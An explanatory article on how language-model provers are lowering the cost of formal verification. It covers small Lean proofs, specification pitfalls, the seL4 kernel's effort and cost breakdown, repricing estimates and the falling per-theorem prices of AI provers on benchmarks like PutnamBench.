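# AI Proof Automation and the Cost of Formal Verification

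## What a machine-checked proof is and what it costs

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked logic, that a system meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. The specification states precisely what property must hold, for example that a program never reads memory outside its own, or that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Most engineers instead test software by running it on some inputs and checking the results. Testing finds many bugs, but it covers only a sample of the possible inputs. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many for any test suite to run, but a proof of a few lines can cover them all.

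Verification has nevertheless been rare because, according to Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*, the bugs in most systems are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Writing the proofs took PhD-level training and a great deal of labour. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years. Language models have begun to change this balance of costs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

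### One small program and its proof

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs and checking them by machine. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The Lean code below contains a function that returns the larger of two natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero up), followed by a specification and a proof.

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

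theorem larger_correct (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The part that begins with `def` is the program. The statement of the theorem, up to the second `:=`, is the specification. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The three clauses of the statement are that the result is at least a, that it is at least b, and that it is one of the two. The last two lines are the proof. `unfold` replaces the name `larger` with its definition, and `split` divides the problem at the `if`. In one case a ≤ b and the function returns b, so the proof must show that a ≤ b, b ≤ b, and b equals a or b. In the other case b < a and the function returns a, and the three clauses are just as easy to prove. `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, proves both cases.

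Commands such as `split` and `omega` are tactics. They build a proof term, an expression in Lean's underlying logic, and a small separate program called the kernel accepts or rejects that term. In this logic a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of type `Nat`. A proof of "A and B" is a pair made up of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of a claim about all numbers a and b is a function that takes any two numbers and returns a proof of the claim for those two. The kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the theorem's statement. The Rocq manual also describes Rocq's kernel as a type checker, and it uses the name "de Bruijn criterion" for the policy of keeping the kernel small and separate from the machinery around it. The Lean reference manual points out that a bug in a tactic does not make the whole system unsound, because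 the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

If a programmer swaps the two outcomes, the function returns the smaller number. For a = 1 and b = 2 it returns 1, which makes the clause b ≤ `larger a b` false. No term of the required type exists, so `omega` stops with an error.

Suppose instead that the program is right and somebody forgets the third clause of the specification. What is left, that the result is at least a and at least b, looks reasonable, and the correct program satisfies it. So does this one:

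```
def wrong (a b : Nat) : Nat := a + b

theorem wrong_passes (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ wrong a b ∧ b ≤ wrong a b := by
  unfold wrong
  omega
```

For 3 and 5 this function returns 8, and the kernel accepts the proof. The result is at least 3 and at least 5, and the theorem claims no more than that. A specification that applied only when a < b and b < a would be weaker still, because no pair of numbers would qualify and every program would pass. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) lists both weak claims about the result and hypotheses that nothing satisfies among the ways a theorem about software can be true but useless. Such flaws are easy to spot in a specification of three clauses, but real specifications can run to thousands of lines, and some programs with machine-checked proofs have turned out to be wrong for this sort of reason.

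### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is mechanical

`omega` could finish the proof above because the arithmetic was simple and the program had no loop. For a loop, somebody has to invent a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and still holds after each one. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a method that computes the integer square root of a number N. It starts with r = 0 and adds 1 to r while (r+1)² ≤ N. The specification is r² ≤ N < (r+1)². The right half is immediate, because the loop stops only when (r+1)² exceeds N. The left half needs an invariant, because the loop may run any number of times and a proof cannot follow every run separately. The invariant is r² ≤ N. It holds at the start because 0 ≤ N, and each pass happens only if (r+1)² ≤ N, so it still holds after r increases by 1.

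That invariant takes a moment to think of, but a proof about an operating system needs many invariants and intermediate lemmas. They depend on one another, and a bad choice early on may show up only weeks later. No general method produces them, because Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, a research company that builds verification tools, says the most impressive results came from "years of very tedious work by very clever people". Once a complete proof term exists, checking it requires no invention. The kernel goes through the term piece by piece and checks whether each piece follows the rules.

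A language-model prover is a language model, alone or as a team of agents, that writes proofs for a proof assistant to check. It can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be useful because, as Kleppmann notes, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Failed attempts take time and money but do not end up in the result, so it makes sense to let an untrusted AI write proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura, makes the same argument in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He writes that the kernel, which checks the proofs, is a few thousand lines of code, small enough to audit completely, and that the AI does not have to be trusted.

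The trusted base inside that boundary is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean: the specification, the kernel, the stated assumptions and, for compiled code, a mathematical description of the machine. In pure mathematics, the part that a person has to read can be very short. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a brief statement and a proof that runs to hundreds of pages. A reader can check that the Lean statement expresses the theorem and rely on the kernel to check the proof. This is harder for software because its specifications are longer and fewer people have looked at them.

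### Tools that hand the work to a solver

In Dafny, a programming language with verification built in, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, the programmer writes the specification next to the code. The tool turns both into logical formulas, and an automatic solver searches for a proof without step-by-step guidance. The solver is usually Z3, which came out of Microsoft. Z3 is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. SMT solvers handle only a restricted logical language, which often lets them return a result in seconds. According to Galois, Amazon runs such solvers a billion times a day on the access controls of its S3 storage service.

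When the Dafny team stripped all the hand-written hints from 326 programs, Z3 still verified 243 of them. The square-root method, however, cannot be verified in Dafny until somebody adds the invariant. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) report that users generally have to supply material such as preconditions, postconditions, loop invariants and auxiliary functions, and that this still takes significant manual effort. Language models can write much of this material. *DafnyPro* (2026), a system that generates such annotations, reached 86% correct proofs on the benchmark DafnyBench with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now an old model.

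Solvers have two drawbacks that matter for cost. The first is that a proof can break when the solver is updated, or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning, as de Moura complains. A slide deck from Lean (2026) presents this brittleness as the background to the start of the Lean project in 2013. De Moura has an interest in the comparison but also created Z3, so the criticism is partly of de Moura's own earlier tool. The second drawback is that a Dafny user has to trust the solver and the translation into formulas, both large programs, with no small kernel to recheck the answer. Lean also has plenty of automation, such as `omega`, but its kernel still checks the output.

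### Five parts of the cost

The cost of a verified program has five parts: writing and reviewing the specification, building the machine model, finding the proof, checking it, and repairing it when the program changes.

People disagree most about the specification. Kleppmann thinks writing one is vastly easier than writing the proof by hand. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. Both points seem right for a sorting routine or a compression library. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* is more pessimistic about nearly all other software. It argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have clean specifications but are a tiny, unrepresentative niche. Galois spent several years formalizing the PDF document format. Because every PDF reader repairs malformed files in its own way, the resulting specification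 matched neither what real readers do nor an agreed idea of what they should do. Kleppmann and de Moura may therefore be right about the software that people have verified so far, but their points may not extend to software like a web browser.

Language models can also help here through autoformalization, which automatically translates ordinary mathematics or requirements into a proof assistant's language. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that the coding agent Claude Code produced arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in Clever, a Lean benchmark of small programs. Somebody still has to review these specifications, because a program can meet a specification that doesn't suit its purpose. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) argues that whether a specification suits its purpose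 usually depends on the world outside the program, where a better programming language is not much help.

The machine model is a mathematical description of how a processor and operating system behave, and proofs about compiled code depend on it. The theorem about `larger` didn't need one because Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but real processors work with fixed-size numbers. A programmer might find the larger of two integers by subtracting b from a and checking the sign, which is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But if a = 2,000,000,000 and b = −2,000,000,000, the difference of 4,000,000,000 doesn't fit in a 32-bit integer. The processor's result wraps round to −294,967,296, and the function wrongly picks b. A proof that ignored wrapping would succeed even though the compiled function is wrong. Concurrent programs require many more decisions about what to model. Before proving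 anything about a queue shared by several threads, Tolmach and Klaus ask whether memory allocation can fail, whether callbacks can re-enter and which operations are atomic. However, a good model of one processor can serve many programs.

Finding the proof has been the main expense. Teams used to measure it in person-years, but with a language-model prover they pay for tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The proof-to-code ratio, the lines of proof divided by the lines of the program verified, is a rough measure of size. Dafny reports a ratio of about 8 for CompCert, a verified C compiler. The ratio for seL4 is about 23. This ratio was a fair proxy for effort when people typed every line, but it is a weaker guide to the cost of AI-written proofs because a language model can produce a long, clumsy proof cheaply.

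Checking a proof takes computer time and, if an AI wrote it, some extra care. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, since code in a Lean file can do more than prove theorems. It describes increasingly strict checks for such proofs. The strictest builds the proof in a sandbox and compares the theorem proved with a trusted copy of the statement.

When a program changes, its proof may have to change too. If somebody rewrites `larger` to test b ≤ a instead of a ≤ b, the two-line proof still works, because `split` and `omega` run again on the new cases. Long proofs seldom keep working unchanged. In a 2025 trial with Claude Code, Galois found halfway through a formalization that an important theorem was false for the data type it had chosen. To replace the type, the agent had to rewrite several definitions and proofs, which it did under close supervision after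 one failed approach.

AI proof automation directly helps with finding and repairing proofs; checking them already took little effort. A language model can also draft specifications and machine models, but the kernel cannot check whether a draft is faithful, so people still have to review it. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, think this review has already become the bottleneck.

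### The question of scale

AI makes proofs cheaper, but it also produces more software to verify. De Moura gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents built in two weeks for under $20,000, and noted in February 2026 that AI could not yet prove it correct. In *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?*, Dodds (2026) observes that the need for verification is growing just as its cost may be dropping, and suggests that AI systems themselves may need it most. The symmetric scaling hypothesis is that rising AI capability lowers the cost of proof at least as fast as it raises the complexity of what must be proved. If so, verification can keep pace with the systems AI builds; otherwise, the unverified share of the world's software could keep growing even as individual proofs get cheaper.

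## seL4: the cost of verifying an operating-system kernel by hand

The proof of seL4 is the usual benchmark for how much work verification takes when people write the proofs. Researchers at the Australian centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales completed it in July 2009. An operating-system kernel is the software that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where its bugs can affect the whole machine. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) A microkernel such as seL4 keeps this privileged code to a minimum. It manages threads, memory and messages between programs, while even device drivers run as ordinary programs outside it. A program may act on an object only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and carries rights to it.

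seL4 is small but not simple. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, the team's fullest account, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain that cutting a kernel down this far leaves parts that depend heavily on one another. Much of the effort of the proof comes from these dependencies.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel three times in Isabelle. The abstract specification describes what every system call does but not how. The executable specification, which a tool translates from a prototype written in Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third is the C code, together with a formal model of what C programs mean.

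The scheduler, which decides what runs next, looks different at each level. In the abstract specification it picks any runnable thread, or the idle thread. In the executable specification it searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest. In C the queues are linked lists, and the code follows pointers through them.

A lower-level description refines a higher-level one if the higher-level one allows everything the lower-level one can do. To prove this, the team defined which states of the two descriptions correspond, then showed that whenever the lower-level one takes a step from a corresponding state, the higher-level one can take a step to a state that corresponds to the result. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

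Proving the invariants took the most work. When the scheduler follows a pointer in a queue, the proof depends on that pointer leading to a real thread. Any kernel function that writes to memory might break this, so the team had to prove that none does. *seL4*, an earlier and shorter account by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports about 80 such invariants on the executable specification. According to that paper, the finished proof implies that the kernel never crashes, never overruns a buffer or follows a null pointer, and always returns from a system call.

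These guarantees rest on assumptions. In 2009 the team trusted the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code to be correct. They also left out 1,200 lines of start-up code, so the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 project now states its theorem for the binary code of the ARM and 64-bit RISC-V versions, and adds proofs of integrity (nobody changes data without permission) and confidentiality.

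### Where the 20 person-years went

Klein and colleagues break the effort down as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |

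Writing the kernel took about a tenth of the total effort. Of the 20.5 person-years of verification, 9 went into work that other projects could reuse, such as the model of C and libraries about fixed-size machine words. About 11 went into proofs specific to seL4. The team forecast that a similar proof for a new kernel would take them 6 person-years, but they were experts who would already have had their own tools. Of the 8 person-years spent on the first refinement, 80% went into establishing invariants. The second refinement took less effort because the team could reuse those invariants and had to prove hardly any about the C code.

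The whole project cost $362 per line of code, and the team estimated that a repeat would cost $127 per line. An industry rule of thumb for certifying software at a high assurance level, without a proof that covers the code, was $1,000 per line. Even proof by hand could therefore compete with the most careful conventional engineering, though not with ordinary engineering. The team forecast 8 person-years for a verified successor, twice the 4 that a standard cost model gave for an unverified kernel of seL4's size.

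Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the C proof began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were slips such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

seL4's proof-to-code ratio of about 23 comes from dividing 200,000 lines of Isabelle by 8,700 lines of C. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's designers, criticizes this figure in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025). People wrote only about 165,000 of the 200,000 lines and a tool generated the rest, so counting only the handwritten proofs lowers the ratio to 19. Heiser's larger objection is that the ratio ignores how much the specification requires. For example, a sorting function might have to return a list in order, or a list in order that also contains exactly the original numbers. The same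 code can meet both specifications, but the second proof is longer. SeKVM, a verified hypervisor, has a ratio of only 6.4, but its specification has 1,700 lines, compared with 4,900 for seL4.

The ratio also depends on how lines are counted, as the C compiler CompCert shows. Dafny's figure is about 8, but *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* reports that proofs take up 44% of CompCert's Rocq text and the compiler and language semantics 24%, which is less than two lines of proof per line of definition. Presumably the two counts separate program from proof differently. CompCert should also be easier to verify than seL4. Its developers wrote it in Rocq's own language, so they needed no model of C to reason about their own code. They could also prove its translation passes one at a time, whereas seL4's invariants involve the whole kernel.

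### What later changes cost

The 2009 proof covered one version of the kernel. Klein and colleagues updated it for years afterwards as the kernel changed, and recorded how much effort several of the changes took.

A small optimisation that took a day to program took one person two or three days to verify. A new system call that bundles a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Extending the first, limited kernel to the full one, with interrupts and page tables, took 1.5 to 2 person-years of re-verification, about 32% of the time spent until then. The old invariants needed little adjustment, but the new features required many new ones, and each had to hold across the entire kernel.

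The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much work it takes to repair a proof. The clearest example is reply capabilities, a feature that made calls between programs faster. It changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, 17% of the original proof effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and many proofs relied on that. The new feature created and deleted them on the fly. Some conditions the proofs now needed turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again everywhere.

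The integrity proof took only 7.4 person-months because it built on the earlier work. The team proved the property on the short abstract specification, and the existing refinement proof extended it to the C code. They estimate that a direct proof on the code would have taken ten times as long. Confidentiality is harder to carry over from the specification to the code, and its proof took about 41 person-months. Almost half of that time went into making the abstract specification deterministic and updating the existing proofs to match.

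By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. A slide in *Proof Engineering* (Klein, Matichuk and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the experience as "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." The only maintenance that disappeared was fixing implementation bugs in the verified code.

### Does a longer statement need a longer proof?

Several members of the team wanted to predict the cost of a proof before starting it. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. They came from four parts of the seL4 verification and from the two largest software proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. The study found a consistent quadratic relationship between the size of a statement and the size of its proof.

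Blanchette and colleagues, who include Matichuk, explain how the study measured both sizes. The size of a statement is the number of different defined terms in it, in the definitions of those terms, and so on down. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to prove the lemma from scratch, including every lemma it depends on. Otherwise a one-line corollary of a huge theorem would count as a short proof. The study also used an "idealized" statement size, which leaves out any term whose definition the proof never expands.

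For JinjaThreads, a formalization of a dialect of Java and one of the two archive projects, Blanchette and colleagues give the fitted curve with idealized sizes:

proof lines ≈ 0.12x² + 16.48x + 283

A statement that rests on 100 terms should then need about 3,100 lines of proof, and one that rests on 200 should need about 8,400. Doubling the number of terms multiplies the proof's length by 2.7 here, and by nearly four once the curve's squared term dominates. The curve accounts for 71% of the variation in proof size, but only 35% with the raw count.

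That gap makes the result less useful for forecasting, because nobody can compute the idealized size until the proof exists. The curve also doesn't transfer between projects. When Blanchette and colleagues ran the same analysis on the whole archive, about half of the entries fitted poorly or had too few lemmas to fit at all. Most software verification projects fitted well, but the coefficient of x² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29 across all the good fits. In one formalization of a process language, nearly every lemma mentioned the same large definition, so short and long proofs had statements of the same size. These results come from proofs that people wrote in Isabelle, and a language model's proofs might follow a different curve if they are wordier.

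Still, a quadratic relationship between specification size and proof size makes sense for seL4, because each invariant must be proved to hold for each piece of code that could break it. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues found in *Productivity for proof engineering* (2014) that person-weeks of effort grow in proportion to lines of proof, so doubling the size of a specification could more than double the labour. In April 2025, Heiser concluded on the blog microkerneldude that nobody would soon verify anything really like seL4 at significantly less cost.

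### What language models can prove about seL4

Early attempts gave Heiser little reason to worry. In one, GPT-4 proved 20% of a set of the easier seL4 theorems, nearly 40% of which have one-line proofs. In another, small models trained to write whole proofs proved 88 of 1,077 theorems.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) did far better in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. They trained a model of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on individual steps from existing seL4 proofs. At each point in a proof, the model proposes next steps, Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard the dead ends. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends goals to automatic solvers, tries to finish the proof. The system proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of those tested, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone.

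The seL4 proofs are public, so the system could have memorised them. He and colleagues therefore also tested it on theorems about system initialisation, from parts of the project absent from the training data, and it still proved 67.6% of them. Its proofs also tended to differ from the human ones. In one case it used a 29-step argument where the human proof used a single compound command.

The 77.6% success rate overstates how much of the proof work the system can do, because the human proofs of the theorems it proved make up only 36.2% of the proof lines in the test. Those proofs average about three lines each, while the human proofs of the theorems it missed average more than fifteen. The system proved around 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. If effort grows with lines of proof, as Staples and colleagues found, people would still have to do close to two thirds of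 the work.

He and colleagues also report that their system would save 71.1% of human effort if an expert wrote the beginning of each proof and the system finished it. That calculation treats every line as equally hard. The opening lines of a proof often contain the decision that makes the rest easy, so the real saving is probably smaller.

In 72% of the failed runs that He and colleagues analysed for depth, the search went more than 30 steps deep before the budget ran out. By far the most common error was citing a lemma that did not exist or was not available at that point. The general-purpose models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also failed on a theorem with a three-step human proof, because they misused a tactic specific to the project. Those models are now well behind the frontier, and He and colleagues leave agents built on the strongest models to future work, so their figures are better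 read as a lower bound on what AI can do on seL4 in late 2026.

Running the search with a commercial model, either DeepSeek or GPT-4o, cost an average of about $4.10 per theorem attempted. With DeepSeek, the best version proved 52% of a sample of 200 theorems, so each successful proof cost roughly $8 if that average holds for that version.

### Repricing the proof at $12.60 a goal

Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, put a price on the whole project. They count about 70,000 proof goals in the seL4 verification, and about 140,000 distinct goals over the entire history of its repository, since revisions kept replacing old goals with new ones. They charge $12.60 for each, the average cost per problem of another proof agent on a mixture of benchmarks. That gives

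70,000 × $12.60 = $882,000
140,000 × $12.60 = $1,764,000

or roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million.

The saving from AI is smaller than it sounds. At $362 per line, the original project cost about $3.1 million, or about $139,000 per person-year. At that rate, the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4 cost $1.5 million, which is within the range of the AI estimate. This comparison slightly understates the saving, because the repository now holds much more than the 2009 proof. Adding the security, binary and other proofs up to 2014 brings the human total, without the reusable tools, to about 20 person-years, or $2.8 million. On these figures, AI would save between nothing and two thirds of the cost.

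The count of goals is uncertain. Klein and colleagues reported 22,000 lemmas stated and 95,000 proved in 2015, Aspinall and Kaliszyk give 59,000 lemmas, and the dataset that He and colleagues used has 29,125 theorems. At $12.60 each, those 29,125 theorems would cost $367,000. The choice of unit alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than two, and $12.60 may not be the right price.

It is probably too high for most goals. Sledgehammer proves about 40% of He and colleagues' test theorems without any language model. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* that most obligations in a program proof are routine and that a few are both hard and decisive. Xu and colleagues' measurements on goals from verified programs are consistent with this. With Claude Opus 4.8, their agent spent an average of $3.60 on each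 of the 15 goals that a rival agent could also prove. It proved 14 more that the rival could not, and its overall averages imply that these cost about $25 each. With GPT-5.5, it spent an average of $3.90 on each goal it proved in the full benchmark. At that price, 70,000 goals would cost $273,000.

All these averages leave out the goals that the agent failed to prove, and the cost of proving those is still unknown. A refinement theorem is not proved until every lemma it depends on is proved, so a 90% success rate, which might be very good in ordinary software, is not enough. The total cost therefore depends heavily on the hardest few per cent of goals, and an average over successes gives almost no information about them.

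The estimate also assumes that the lemma statements already exist. Somebody had to break the theorem "the C code refines the abstract specification" into tens of thousands of lemmas, each true and small enough to prove. An agent given the finished list doesn't have to do that work. The benchmark systems have the same advantage, because He and colleagues supply the statement and the surrounding library, and Yao and colleagues also fix the statements in advance. Even so, Yao and colleagues' system proved only 60.5% of the tasks in a benchmark drawn from whole repositories, compared with up to 100% on single functions.

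The invariants are the most valuable thing the estimate assumes. Finding and proving them took about 6.4 of the 11 person-years, with no record of how the time was divided between the two. The first refinement led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them because of bugs in the design, so the team was correcting the statements while proving them. The estimate accounts for some of this rework by using the 140,000 goals from the repository's history, but these include only goals that somebody committed, and only along the path that human experts chose. The estimate also omits the 9 person-years spent on tools and libraries, which an agent would rely on at every step.

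The $0.9 to $1.8 million is an estimate for proving seL4 again with its lemmas, invariants and tools already in place. It is probably too high for that job, provided that agents can prove the hardest goals. For a new kernel, it omits most of the cost of designing the proof, and none of these studies gave a prover only the C code and the abstract specification to start from.

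## Language-model provers and the price of a theorem

The seL4 estimate uses $12.60 per goal, the average amount that AxProverBase, a simple proof agent from early 2026, spent per problem. It proved 365 of the 672 competition problems in its main test. By October 2026, another agent had proved all 672 for under $5 each. A price per theorem therefore goes out of date within months, and it depends on both the agent's search method and the model it runs.

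### From a stuck goal to a lemma

The Lean code below defines a function that reverses a list and proves that reversing a list twice gives back the original. `[]` is the empty list, `x :: xs` is a list with first element x and remainder xs, and `++` joins two lists.

```
def rev : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => rev xs ++ [x]

theorem rev_append_one (ys : List Nat) (x : Nat) :
    rev (ys ++ [x]) = x :: rev ys := by
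  induction ys with
  | nil => simp [rev]
  | cons y ys ih => simp [rev, ih]

theorem rev_rev (xs : List Nat) : rev (rev xs) = xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [rev]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, rev_append_one, ih]
```

A language-model prover would start with only the definition and the statement of `rev_rev`. The natural first step is induction, which means proving the claim for the empty list and then showing that it holds for `x :: xs` if it holds for `xs`. Lean returns these as two goals. The tactic `simp`, which simplifies a goal with the equations listed after it, proves the first. It turns the second into

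`rev (rev xs ++ [x]) = x :: xs`

and stops. The induction hypothesis is about `rev (rev xs)`, which does not occur in this goal because `++ [x]` is in the way. Lean reports the goal as unsolved, and from that report the model can work out what is missing, namely a fact about reversing a list with one element added at the end. That fact is `rev_append_one`. Once the model has stated and proved it, the goal becomes `x :: rev (rev xs) = x :: xs`, and the induction hypothesis finishes the proof.

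Some provers propose one step at a time and read the new goals after each, as He and colleagues' system did on seL4. Others write a whole proof, send it to the checker, and revise it or start again if it fails. Recent agents do some of both. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple one. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns errors and open goals. When the model submits the file, a separate validator compares it with the original statement. If the validator rejects it, a language model summarizes what has succeeded and failed so far, and the next round starts from that summary. The loop stops when the proof passes or the money runs out, and one successful attempt took 1,123 rounds.

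The agent can also search Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, for results to reuse. When Moalla and colleagues removed library search along with the tools for testing fragments and inspecting goals, h1 solved 49 of 100 competition problems instead of 69. Searching would help less with `rev`, because Lean's library has the same theorem about its own reversing function but nothing about a function that a programmer has just defined.

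Larger proofs need many lemmas, and some agents record them in a graph. CoCo-Prover, by Yao and colleagues, draws an arrow from each lemma to the theorems whose proofs use it. For each lemma or theorem, a second graph records the steps tried and the goals that each step left. To prove a goal, the agent needs one step whose resulting goals it can all prove. Before CoCo-Prover adds a new lemma, it tests the statement on random inputs, because any work that relies on a false lemma is wasted. If a false lemma passes the test, the first graph shows which work depended on it, and the agent discards only that work.

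### Training on the kernel's verdict

Developers can also use the checker to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a reward, and adjusts itself to make rewarded choices more likely. For theorem proving, the reward can depend only on whether the kernel accepts the proof, so nobody has to grade the attempts.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, is the best-known early example. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, using a neural network to suggest tactics. Whenever Lean's kernel accepted a result, training taught the network to favour the tactics that had led to it. The improved network could then solve harder statements, whose solutions were used in the next round of training. Even mistranslated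 problems were useful, because a proof or disproof of the wrong statement is still valid Lean.

A yes-or-no reward gives no guidance while every attempt fails, so this kind of training needs difficult statements that the system can still sometimes prove. For each of the hardest competition problems, DeepMind generated variations and trained AlphaProof on them during the attempt. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean. It took up to three days to solve some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each.

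### General models catch up

Several companies then trained their own provers, including DeepSeek with DeepSeek-Prover, ByteDance with Seed-Prover and Harmonic with Aristotle. The usual benchmark was PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam competition problems stated in Lean. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and its median score is typically zero.

Specially trained provers had a clear advantage at first. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), which introduced AxProverBase, includes a leaderboard from January 2026. On it, GPT-5 solved 28 problems in a plain loop of ten tool calls, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 with 1,024 attempts per problem, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 581. Aleph, an agent that the company Logical Intelligence fine-tuned for proofs about code, came first with 668.

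That same month, a team using only general models solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. The team's agent ran on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, and Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, contrasted it with systems that rely on heavy specialised training. According to *MerLean-Prover* (2026), Aristotle solved 10 of the problems and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, though the specialised AxiomProver also solved all 12.

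By autumn several agents had solved all of PutnamBench. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports a full score with the general model Claude Opus 5. Its agent, called Forall below, has a second session of the model review each finished proof. The table shows how the results and costs changed.

| System | Date | Solved | Cost per problem |
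|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 581 | 10 days on H20 chips |
| Aleph | January 2026 | 668 | $68 |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 365 | $12.60 |
| Aleph | August 2026 | 672 | $74 |
| Forall with Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | 672 | $4.72 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 672 | $17.86 |

PutnamBench therefore no longer separates the best systems, except by price. General models also lead on newer tests. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) has 100 theorems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proved all of them in October, compared with 86 for Aristotle. In h1, the cheap general model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 of 100 hard algebra problems, while the published score of Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean, is 34.

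Training on proofs may still matter despite these results. Galois thinks Anthropic probably trains its models on Lean mathematics, and other laboratories may well do the same. If so, some of the specialised training now happens when the general models are trained, and the cost per theorem excludes it.

### What the published prices include

Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, illustrate how expensive provers had become by citing $50 a problem for the perfect Putnam 2025 score and over $40 a problem for the top PutnamBench result. The first figure is a budget, since *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) gives about $50 as the default limit per problem, and the hardest problem had a limit of $1,000. Moalla and colleagues put the limit for all twelve problems at $1,800, or $150 each. With GPT-5.2 alone, h1 solved the same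 twelve problems for $565.

AxProverBase's $12.60 figure may understate the price of a finished proof. If the agent spent that much on each PutnamBench problem, including the ones it failed to solve, the proofs it found cost about $23 each on average.

The last few problems cost far more than the average. The January leaderboard lists Aleph at three spending limits. With up to $100 per problem, it solved 500 at an average of $23. Raising the limit to $400 brought the total to 637 and the average to $54, which implies that the extra 137 proofs cost about $167 each. The next 31, under a limit of $1,400, cost about $356 each. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the whole set cost $49,714 in August, including failed attempts, and that the most expensive problem cost $1,469.

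Forall proved all 672 two months later for $3,169, about a sixteenth as much. Its most expensive proof cost $34 before review. Lwin also lists an agent with DeepSeek V4 that solved the full set for an average of $0.17 per problem. These systems ran under different conditions. Many Putnam solutions have also been public for decades, so they may have been in some of the models' training data. But memorization cannot explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in h1 it proved all six of that year's problems for about $8 each.

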